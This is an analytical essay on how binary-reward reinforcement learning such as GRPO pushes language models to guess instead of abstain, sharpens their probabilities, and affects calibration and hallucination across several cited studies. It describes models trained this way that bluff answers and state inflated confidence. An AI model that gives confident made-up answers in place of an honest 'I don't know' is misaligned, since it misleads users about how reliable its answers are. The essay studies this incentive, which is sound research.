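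Suppose a question has a finite set of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions. A binary grader scores each response 0 or 1, giving 0 to every abstention and 1 to at least one other response. The model has no access to the answer key, so from its point of view several graders are possible, one for each answer that might be right. Its beliefs are a probability distribution over these graders. For any such beliefs, no abstention has the highest expected score (Observation 1).

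Write g(r) for the score of response r. Every possible grader gives a 1 to something, so

Σ_r P(g(r) = 1) ≥ P(some response scores 1) = 1

The inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. A finite sum can reach 1 only if at least one term is above zero, so at least one response has a positive chance of scoring 1. Its expected score equals that chance, and abstaining has an expected score of 0, so there is always some answer with a higher expected score than abstaining.

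A model with no idea of someone's birthday can pick any date and expect to score 1/365, or about 0.003. On a multiple-choice question with four options, it can expect 0.25. The advantage of guessing shrinks as the model knows less, but it never disappears. Under this reward, a model should give its most likely answer whether it is 1% or 99% sure, so the self-knowledge in Schulman's argument doesn't affect the best response.

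The observation describes the best response to a reward, which training may not reach, and it assumes that the grader works. But the same incentive appears when developers compare finished models. Of ten influential benchmarks that OpenAI examined, nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the other, WildBench, language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with some problems, which may include hallucinations, should get 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer. Developers who keep the model version that scores best on such tests will tend to keep one that guesses.

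### What one update does to eight answers

An optimum says little about how a model gets there, so it helps to follow a single step of training. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often eight or sixteen. The algorithm scores each one and converts the score into an *advantage*, which measures how far the answer did better or worse than the rest of its group:

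advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times. Two answers are right, four are wrong, and two are "I don't know". The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.43.

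| Answer | Number | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Wrong | 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training discourages each "I don't know" exactly as much as each false answer, because the algorithm receives no information that distinguishes them.

Although a wrong answer and an abstention score the same, the reward favours attempts over abstentions as a group. The advantages of the six attempts add up to +1.15, because the two right ones outweigh the four wrong ones, while those of the two abstentions add up to −1.15. On balance, training therefore reinforces anything the attempts have in common, such as naming a date in a confident sentence, even though two thirds of them were false, and it discourages anything the abstentions have in common. If the model carries these habits over to other questions,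 it will attempt more of them, including some where it knows nothing.

Under this reward, an abstention can never score above its group's average, because it scores 0 and the average of zeros and ones is never below 0. If the group contains a right answer, the abstention scores below average, and training makes it less likely. *The Missing "I Don't Know" (2026)* makes a similar point about GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where any response without the right number earns zero. But it understates the problem by concluding that no reward signal affects the choice to decline.

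A penalty for wrong answers can change a model's incentive to guess only if abstaining gets a different score. Kang and colleagues' model learned to guess when it received +2 for a right answer and −3 for anything else, including abstaining. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these rewards into exactly the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

Now suppose that none of the eight answers is right. Every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. (Programs usually add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from the group, whether it invented eight birthdays or admitted eight times that it didn't know. Abstaining would be most useful on these questions, and the model's behaviour on them depends on what it learned elsewhere.

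A model that guesses a person's birthday at random has about a 2.2% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. GRPO gives the most weight to rare successes, so if one answer is right and seven are wrong, the right one has an advantage of +2.65, seven times that of each right answer in a group with seven right and one wrong. The update makes the true date more likely for that person, which is a gain, but it also reinforces the habit of guessing.

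With GRPO and a binary reward, a model that never produces a right answer learns nothing from its failures, because its groups of answers carry no signal. In practice, earlier training on text has to supply the first successes. This supports a view of language models that Patel suggested and Sutton rejected, that imitation gives a model a starting point from which it gets answers right some of the time and can then learn from experience.

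Some algorithms do learn from such failures. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, scored right answers +1 and wrong ones −1, and also updated their model on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. When they trained only on those problems, the model could solve more of the difficult test problems than before, given 256 attempts at each. So a model can learn from wrong answers even when it has no right one to compare them with. But this reward also depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so "I don't know" would earn −1, the same as a wrong answer.

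### Why probabilities drift towards certainty

A binary reward also changes how the model divides its probability among the answers it does give. Suppose a model faces many questions of one kind, each with two candidate answers. The answer favoured by the model's information is right 60% of the time, and the other is right 40%. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the favoured answer.

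Imitation training minimises cross-entropy, which here is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

This is lowest when 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6. The best imitator therefore matches its probabilities to the frequencies. If it samples its answers from those probabilities, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

The average binary reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This rises linearly with q, so it is highest when q = 1, where the model always gives the favoured answer and is right 60% of the time. Researchers call this concentration of probability *sharpening*.

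| Probability of the favoured answer | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 52% | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 58% | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 59.8% | 1.85 | 0.39 |
| 1.00 | 60% | infinite | 0.40 |

The improvement from 52% to 60% involves no new knowledge. The original model would be just as accurate if it always gave its most likely answer instead of sampling from its answers. Before the training, the model gave that answer a probability of 0.6, which matched its 60% chance of being right. Afterwards the model gives it a probability of 1. It is still the best answer to choose, but the probability no longer measures how likely it is to be true.

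This only works if the 60% is an average over many questions, because each question has one right answer, which a model can memorise if it sees the question often enough. Sharpening matters most for new questions, where the model can't have memorised the answer but still puts nearly all its probability on its top answer, as it learned to do in training.

Developers can slow sharpening down with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the two-answer example, suppose the training subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The best q then satisfies

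log(q/(1 − q)) = log(0.6/0.4) + 0.2/β

The best q is about 0.92 with β = 0.1 and almost exactly 1 with β = 0.01. So a strong penalty preserves some of the original uncertainty, but it also limits how much the model can learn from the reward.

Chen and colleagues observed sharpening in a real training run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics, for 20 passes over a set of competition problems. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%, while its accuracy on a separate test stayed at about 72%. On two harder benchmarks, average single-attempt accuracy barely changed between the fifth and twentieth passes, from 37.3% to 37.7%, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

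The two-answer example shows why one of these figures can rise while the other falls. A model with q = 0.6 will almost certainly produce both candidates in 256 attempts, so it will give the right answer at least once on nearly every question. A model with q = 1 produces only the favourite, so it succeeds on 60% of the questions regardless of the number of attempts.

In the same run, Chen and colleagues found that a fair number of problems the original model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, though more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. The overall fall therefore doesn't prove that a binary reward adds nothing. Because these were mathematics problems, the results show that probability concentrates on fewer solutions, but they don't show that factual answers become overconfident. GPT-4's poorer calibration after reinforcement learning fits the same pattern, but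 OpenAI trained it on human feedback, so it isn't a direct test of a binary reward either.

In practice, training stops well before every probability reaches 1, so some useful differences between probabilities can remain, as they did in the token probabilities of Damani and colleagues' model. A developer might be able to rescale such probabilities to match how often the answers are correct. A reader who uses them without rescaling will overestimate how reliable the answers are.

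### The assumption that fails

Most of Schulman's argument still holds. Models do have some information about which questions they can answer correctly, and imitation can teach them to write "I don't know". A false answer is also less likely to pass a check against a reference answer than to convince a rater who goes by what sounds right. But the argument wrongly assumes that a made-up answer will score worse than "I don't know". Goldberg ranks a right answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer. The binary reward gives abstentions and wrong answers the same score, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

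"I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer because the people who design the reward set it that way. Silver and Sutton have good reason to want a check against the world, but such a check can only establish whether a stated birthday is correct, not how much "I don't know" is worth. In ordinary life, the consequences decide that. OpenAI points out that people who invent birthdays soon embarrass themselves. A reward based on what happened to someone who relied on the answer might therefore discourage bluffing, whereas one based only on matching the answer key leaves out the harm that a confident error does.

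## In matched experiments, which training gives better accuracy and better calibration?

The idea that reinforcement learning damages calibration became widely known through GPT-4. In 2023, OpenAI tested the model on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and compared the probabilities it gave to the options with how often those options were right. The pretrained model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, so its probabilities were off by less than one percentage point on average. After post-training, the error was 0.074.

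This is weak evidence about outcome training, because the post-training relied mainly on RLHF. The post-training also greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, where the pretrained model had done only slightly better than its predecessor. Turning a model into a chatbot may itself add some overconfidence. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), chat models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

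Reasoning before answering may also cause poor calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked models each question many times and grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but finished chat models were not. Pretrained models also stopped being reliably calibrated when they reasoned step by step first, even without reinforcement learning.

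Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining tends to remove miscalibration because correcting it lowers the loss. But this correction requires the model to predict how likely it is to arrive at a given answer before it starts writing, and a long chain of reasoning makes that hard to predict. If only one of two compared models reasons, a difference in their calibration can therefore be an effect of reasoning rather than training.

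### Two methods, 500 questions

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with GRPO on Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and separately on 500 messages to classify as safe or unsafe. They then tested the models on other items from the same data sets and on two new ones, OpenBookQA for science questions and XSTest for safety. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its final answer token, such as "B" or "Unsafe".

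On CommonsenseQA, the smallest model started with an accuracy of 67.5% and an ECE of 0.299. SFT raised its accuracy only to 68.6% but cut its ECE to 0.074. GRPO raised accuracy to 73.7% and left ECE at 0.244. The other results look similar: SFT had the lower ECE in all 12 combinations of model and data set, and GRPO had the higher accuracy in 11. These are the averages over the three model sizes, including a modified version of GRPO that the researchers proposed:

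| Training | Accuracy, same data sets | ECE | Accuracy, new data sets | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.2% | 0.209 | 83.0% | 0.156 |
| SFT | 81.4% | 0.058 | 85.0% | 0.068 |
| GRPO | 84.1% | 0.150 | 87.9% | 0.115 |
| Modified GRPO | 83.6% | 0.104 | 89.0% | 0.066 |

GRPO lowered ECE mostly by making more answers right. On the data sets used for training, accuracy rose by 7 percentage points and ECE fell by 6. A model that was about 98% or 99% sure of everything before and after training would show this pattern, and most predictions did stay close to 100% confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that RLVR makes models excessively confident in wrong answers.

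The comparison is uneven because the data sets contain no example reasoning, so SFT trained the models on the answer token alone, while GRPO let them write up to 256 tokens and reason first. Reasoning could explain much of GRPO's higher accuracy and some of its overconfidence. The researchers also chose the best checkpoint of each run by its score on the test set, which makes both methods look better than they are. Finally, the tasks tested everyday knowledge and content moderation, which are quite different from recalling an obscure birthday.

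### What the answer token measures

To find out why GRPO left the models overconfident, Yaldiz and colleagues had the starting models answer each training question 64 times. In 95% to almost 100% of the responses, the final answer token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right. They conclude that GRPO had no well-calibrated responses to reinforce.

That can't be the whole explanation, because a binary reward would not favour such responses anyway. A right answer earns 1 whether the model gave it a probability of 0.7 or 0.99. According to the paper's appendix, GRPO would raise the answer token's probability every time the answer earned a reward, even if the token were calibrated at 0.7.

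A second experiment shows why the probabilities are so extreme. The researchers took a question that a model had answered with near-certainty and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from a different question that led to another option. The model switched to the new option in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. So the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model produces the answer token. A high probability for "B" at that point measures how clearly the reasoning supports B, not how likely B is to be true.

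Suppose a model's reasoning leads to B in seven attempts out of ten and to C in the other three, and each time it gives the final letter a probability of 0.99. The model's uncertainty is in which line of reasoning it will write. A user who reads one response therefore sees 99% confidence, but would see only 70% support for B after sampling all ten.

The modified version of GRPO trains the reasoning as usual but gives the final answer token a separate cross-entropy loss. The target is a probability of 1 for the chosen option if the answer is right, and an equal probability for every option if it is wrong. The equal target lowers the model's confidence without making it pick a letter that contradicts its reasoning.

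This change lowered ECE in all 12 combinations, by up to 8 percentage points, but reduced accuracy on CommonsenseQA for the two larger models. Even a model trained perfectly on this loss would be slightly overconfident. With K options and a probability p that the answer is right, the loss is lowest when the token's probability is p + (1 − p)/K. For five options and an answer that is right 70% of the time, the token's probability would be 76%.

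Developers can also rescale a trained model's probabilities without retraining it. Yaldiz and colleagues used isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from the model's probabilities to its observed accuracy. On the moderation data, this reduced the ECE of ordinary GRPO from 0.11–0.12 to 0.04–0.05, about the same as SFT. On XSTest, which wasn't used to fit the curve, the ECE after rescaling ranged from 0.016 to 0.128. Without AUROC figures, it's unclear how well any of these models separated right answers from wrong ones.

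### Three methods on one data set

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) measured AUROC in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 35,000 examples using SFT, GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model.

Four of the seven tasks were classification, where confidence was the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. The others were school mathematics and the short factual questions of TriviaQA, with and without supporting documents. For these three, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The averages over all seven tasks were:

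| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

GRPO and DPO both did much worse than SFT, but neither clearly made the model's confidence less reliable overall than it was before training. GRPO left AUROC about the same as the starting model's and slightly improved ECE. DPO lowered AUROC but also improved ECE. The paper's abstract states that both methods degraded the reliability of the model's confidence, but the results don't support this for GRPO.

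SFT was also the most accurate method here. Most of its lead over GRPO came from the classification tasks, where the models seem to have given a label without reasoning first. This is consistent with the suspicion that reasoning accounted for much of GRPO's advantage in Yaldiz and colleagues' experiments.

The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the SFT result shows that SFT can repair calibration after reinforcement learning, and the GRPO result shows the effect of further reinforcement learning. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar repair of a Llama 3.1 model that had become overconfident after DPO. It also reports that when developers fine-tune a model for better performance past a certain point, keeping the calibration error low takes an explicit penalty.

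Neither study of Qwen3 shows what GRPO does to a well-calibrated model. Yaldiz and colleagues expect such a model to become overconfident too, but left that experiment for future work.

The repair gave developers more control over how often the model searched. Xie and colleagues let the model look up supporting documents for a TriviaQA question whenever its confidence fell below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions the starting model looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few of its confidence scores lay between those values. With the SFT model, the share rose from 2% to 84%. The SFT model was only slightly better at selecting which questions to look up. It gained 8.3 percentage points of accuracy by looking up 19% of the questions, and the starting model gained 7.9 by looking up 22%.

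### Confident errors on trivia questions

TriviaQA without documents is the part of this experiment closest to recalling facts from memory. Training hardly changed the model's accuracy, which was 54.2% at the start, 52.5% after SFT and 54.4% after GRPO. But ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.050 with SFT and to 0.191 with GRPO. Xie and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower average ECE to its higher accuracy, but higher accuracy can't explain the fall on these questions.

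A more detailed breakdown does explain it. The researchers sorted each model's answers by confidence and divided them into ten groups of equal size. Here are six of those groups, from the least confident to the most confident:

| Group | Accuracy after SFT | Confidence after SFT | Accuracy after GRPO | Confidence after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% | 14% | 0% |
| 4 | 23% | 31% | 30% | 0% |
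| 5 | 44% | 46% | 44% | 1% |
| 6 | 64% | 64% | 67% | 96% |
| 7 | 81% | 78% | 79% | 100% |
| 10 | 98% | 94% | 96% | 100% |

After SFT, the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy. After GRPO, the model was almost certain that answers were wrong in groups where less than half were right, and almost certain that they were right in the other groups. The starting model's confidence also jumped from one extreme to the other, but at too low an accuracy. It was 98% confident in a group of answers of which only 34% were right.

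Moving the jump to about 50% removed many confident errors. In the starting model, about 22% of all questions had wrong answers in groups with an average confidence above 95%. After GRPO, about 8% did. But the model also gave very low confidence to more right answers. The share of all questions with right answers in groups with an average confidence of about 1% or less rose from about 4% to 12%.

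A binary reward can reduce confident errors when it applies to the model's judgement of its own answers, as it did here. The benefit appears only when someone asks the model whether its answer is correct, and the judgement is still only yes or no.

### The same labels, scored differently

Both methods learned from the same checked labels, so the difference between the two columns of confidence comes from how each method scores the model's judgement. As with sharpening, the binary reward favours certainty: on average, it is highest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 1 for every answer that is more likely right than wrong, and 0 for the rest, which is the all-or-nothing pattern in the table. The SFT loss, also called the *log loss*, is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score, so it is lowest when the probability of "Yes" equals the chance that the answer is right.

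SFT on verified labels is a way of learning from outcomes, even though it uses the same loss as imitation training. The SFT model learned to reproduce a text, but that text was a "Yes" or "No" that recorded whether an answer had passed a check. Nobody had to write down how sure they were. This changes what the experiments show about imitation.

Yaldiz and colleagues also used a single reference letter to determine both the SFT loss and the GRPO reward. If a model gives only a letter, its expected reward is the probability it assigns to the correct letter, and its SFT loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

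| Probability of the correct letter | Expected reward | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

Lowering the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 0.01% barely reduces the expected binary reward but doubles the log loss. Log loss therefore strongly discourages a model from assigning almost no probability to options it ranks low, while a binary reward barely does.

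Both studies therefore compare loss functions at least as much as they compare learning from text with learning from consequences. Reinforcement learning can also use rewards that aren't binary. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) cites earlier work that used log loss and the Brier score as rewards, though it warns that using them alone may reduce accuracy.

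A fairer test of the source of the signal would keep the training loss fixed and change where the examples come from. Xie and colleagues report one such comparison on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on the data set's own solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on solutions the model had written itself, keeping only those with the right final answer, raised it to 94.6%. But the data set's solutions weren't false, and the researchers attribute the drop to a style of reasoning that differed from the model's own, so this is evidence about the effect of matching the model's style rather than the effect of training on true statements.

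Training on a model's wrong answers can also improve its calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a form of SFT that trains a model's reasoning and answers on only its correct responses, but trains its stated confidence on all its responses. Calibration got worse when the researchers trained confidence on only the correct responses. An example answer written by an expert usually doesn't show how often the model gets similar questions wrong.

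### Why reasoning can improve stated confidence

The case against reinforcement learning looks weaker when models state their confidence in words. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families on six data sets. Each model stated its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases with matching probability ranges, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

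On TriviaQA, the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had an accuracy of 71.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.129. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model built on the same pretrained model, had an accuracy of 72.7% and an ECE of 0.042. Accuracy was nearly the same, so it can't account for the difference in calibration. More than 80% of the chat model's answers were in the top two confidence ranges, while the reasoning model's answers covered more of the scale.

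DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by fine-tuning on text from its R1 model, without any further reinforcement learning, so this is not a comparison of reinforcement learning with SFT. The model learned its reasoning habits by imitating R1, which had developed them through outcome training.

Other results suggest that the reasoning itself matters more than how a model learned to do it. Qwen3-32B can answer with its reasoning switched on or off. The main results list identical figures for Qwen3 with reasoning and for QwQ, a separate model, which is probably a mistake. The figures differ in another run, where the models chose a phrase without a numerical range. In that run, switching on reasoning lowered Qwen3's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78.

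Even ordinary chat models improved without further training when Yoon and colleagues put three examples of such reasoning in the prompt. GLM-4-32B's ECE on TriviaQA, for example, fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

To find which part of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning improved calibration, the researchers edited the reasoning and asked the model for its confidence again. Removing the explicit discussion of confidence raised ECE only from 0.042 to 0.063. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised it to 0.109. Removing the alternatives the model considered and rejected raised it to 0.161, slightly higher than with no reasoning.

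These findings are compatible with those of Yaldiz and colleagues because the two studies measure confidence differently. When R1-Distill-Qwen was asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, its confidence in Cleisthenes fell while it considered Pericles and rose once it had ruled Pericles out. A confidence estimate stated at the end of the response can reflect that earlier doubt, whereas the probability of the final answer token mostly reflects which name the reasoning settled on. The same response can therefore include a sensible confidence estimate of 75% and an answer token with a probability of 99%.

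Small changes in how a model states its confidence also affect its calibration. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain number instead of one of the ten phrases, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.184, close to the chat model's 0.195. Across four pairs of models and two sets of factual questions, the reasoning models had better AUROC in all eight comparisons but better ECE in only five. Reasoning seems to help a model tell which answers to doubt, but doesn't ensure that it states the right level of confidence.

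Another problem is that the confidence scores a model writes out as text tend to collapse to a handful of values, as Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. They propose reading confidence from the probabilities of a dedicated pair of tokens and training those probabilities directly, which brings back the kind of loss that worked well in SFT.

To be well calibrated, a model also needs to use its reasoning to set its confidence, and a binary reward on the answer doesn't train it to do so. The model that Damani and colleagues trained with RLVR reasoned before answering, yet its stated confidence was no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. That model had 7 billion parameters, while those in Yoon and colleagues' main comparison had 32 billion. Yoon and colleagues found that the benefit of reasoning grows with model size.

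## Do models trained on outcomes state more falsehoods from memory?

Most users never see a model's confidence score, so they care about how often its answers are false. The simplest test is a *closed-book* question, which a model must answer from memory, without a search engine or a supplied document. Outcome training rarely rewards such answers directly, since most of its tasks come from mathematics and code. But it could still make a model better or worse at recalling what it has learned, and it could change how likely the model is to answer questions on subjects it has learned nothing about.

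In May 2025, two groups of researchers tested whether reasoning models hallucinate more than ordinary ones, and they seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six ordinary models with six related reasoning models, pairing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, for example, and Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B. The reasoning models hallucinated more on three tests. On TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, QwQ-32B answered 23.2% of the questions truthfully, compared with 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller chat model from the same company. Li and Ng concluded that reinforcement learning for reasoning significantly increases hallucination.

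Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, sorted reasoning models by how their developers had made them. Some had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on long examples of reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Others had gone through only one of the two. The researchers measured accuracy on SimpleQA and TriviaQA without any supporting documents. All four models with the full sequence beat the ordinary models they were paired with, by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points on SimpleQA and 2.2 to 4.0 on TriviaQA. All eight of the others did worse on at least one of the tests. Here are some of the pairs:

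| Training | Ordinary model → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| RL only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| RL only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| SFT only | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
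| SFT only | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from which models each group tested. Four of the six reasoning models in Li and Ng's comparison learned to reason by imitating text from R1, with no reinforcement learning of their own. Yao and colleagues also found that such models tend to lose accuracy. The losses in these models come from imitation training.

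The real conflict concerns DeepSeek-R1, which both groups compared with DeepSeek-V3:

| Test | Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Recall an obscure fact | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA | Recall a better-known fact | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid stating a popular misconception | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| HalluQA | Answer truthfully in Chinese | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| HaluEval-QA | Pick the true answer from two candidates | 70.6% | 51.8% |

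Since the models are the same, the difference must come from the tests. SimpleQA and TriviaQA accuracy counts only right answers, so guessing can't lower the score. TruthfulQA's original rules, however, count a reply that makes no claim, such as "I have no comment", as truthful. A model that answers more readily can therefore score higher on the first two tests and lower on TruthfulQA, even if the facts it has stored are the same. A later experiment showed that R1 does answer more readily than V3, and this may account for part of the conflict.

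HaluEval-QA supplies both candidate answers, so it doesn't test recall in the usual sense. Some of the scores on it also look odd. Random guessing would get about 50%, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 11.6%, even though it solved 92.8% of the problems in a demanding mathematics test. To score that far below chance, a model must either systematically prefer the false answer or often fail to reply in a form the grader accepts. The second seems more likely, and if so, the score is weak evidence about the model's factual knowledge.

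Li and Ng's results also include an exception. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored higher than GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, on all three tests: 62.4% versus 59.0% on TruthfulQA, 56.0% versus 53.1% on HalluQA, and 70.2% versus 62.6% on HaluEval-QA. These two models were not among the six pairs.

The evidence for the full training sequence has weaknesses too. For Qwen3-32B, Yao and colleagues compared one model with its reasoning switched on and off, so the gain came from reasoning rather than training. They had to compare R1 with the chat version of V3, which had its own fine-tuning, although DeepSeek built R1 from the base version. The models trained with reinforcement learning alone were mostly research projects focused on mathematics, while those with the full sequence were flagship products whose developers had many other reasons to care about facts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that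 they trained no models and call for experiments with stricter controls.

Such experiments are still scarce. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), discusses the two studies together and describes the effect of the full sequence as still under debate.

### Facts a model has but fails to give

Forgetting does not easily explain the steepest losses in Yao and colleagues' results. DeepMath-Zero's accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 20 points, yet its internal numbers had barely changed from the starting model's. On average, they changed almost 300 times less than those of GLM-4-Z1-32B, whose accuracy rose. DeepMath-Zero probably still had most of the facts but no longer produced them reliably.

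The researchers looked for two ways this could happen. In *flaw repetition*, a model circles through the same faulty line of thought, sometimes until it runs out of room to answer. Asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero repeated variants of one invented quotation without end and never gave an answer. In a *think-answer mismatch*, the final answer differs from the one the reasoning had reached. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of the Red Hot Peppers and then answered "Fred Hager". (The paper gives Keppard as the right answer, though the Red Hot Peppers were Jelly Roll Morton's band.)

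A language model found flaw repetition in 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on TriviaQA, compared with 5.8% of GLM-4-Z1-32B's. DeepMath-Zero got about 66% of the questions wrong, so flaw repetition affected roughly 10% of all questions and could explain up to half of the 20-point loss. The original model would have gotten some of those questions wrong anyway.

Yao and colleagues describe lower accuracy as more hallucination, but they didn't count abstentions or unfinished replies separately from false answers. An unfinished reply is useless, but it doesn't tell the user anything false. The study's figures are therefore good evidence that some kinds of training make models worse at answering trivia, but weaker evidence that those models state more falsehoods.

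Results from training on mathematics may also not generalise. In Xie and colleagues' matched experiment, where the tasks included trivia questions, a model's accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at about 54% after GRPO. Reinforcement learning does not seem to reduce recall when some of the reward depends on it.

Yao and colleagues also measured calibration by asking each TriviaQA question ten times and using the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for the GLM model with the full sequence. It rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, which had only SFT. The direction matches the accuracy results, but each comparison uses a single pair of models that differ in many other ways.

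Li and Ng instead looked for a cause in the mathematics of a binary reward. If a model has a probability p of answering correctly, most attempts on a hard question earn nothing and produce no update, while an occasional success produces a large one. In their simplified setting, the average update is proportional to p and its variance to p(1 − p). They describe the variance as extremely high when p is small. In absolute terms it is actually low, but it is large compared with the square of the average:

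variance ÷ average² = p(1 − p) ÷ p² = (1 − p) ÷ p

This ratio is 1 when p is 50% and 99 when p is 1%. So learning from rare successes is very noisy, and a model may need many attempts to learn an obscure fact this way.

They add that a model has to keep its answers varied to find the right one by chance, which raises the risk of false statements. But Chen and colleagues found that probability concentrated on fewer solutions as training went on. Their third argument is that a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no correction, as with the GRPO groups that contain no right answer. This is a good reason to expect outcome training to leave some confident errors in place, but it doesn't explain why the training would create new ones.

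### More answers, more errors

A more likely cause of new errors is *attempt inflation*, in which training turns abstentions into answers. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 40. Training then makes it attempt every question without changing the facts it has stored, and it gets 8 of the 40 it used to decline right. Its accuracy rises from 40% to 48%, and its error rate rises from 20% to 52%.

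More generally, if a model stops declining a share u of the questions and gets a fraction a of them right, then:

- accuracy rises by u × a
- the error rate rises by u × (1 − a)
- right answers minus wrong ones change by u × (2a − 1)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the extra answers help only when more than half are right. That is unlikely if the model used to decline the questions it was least able to answer.

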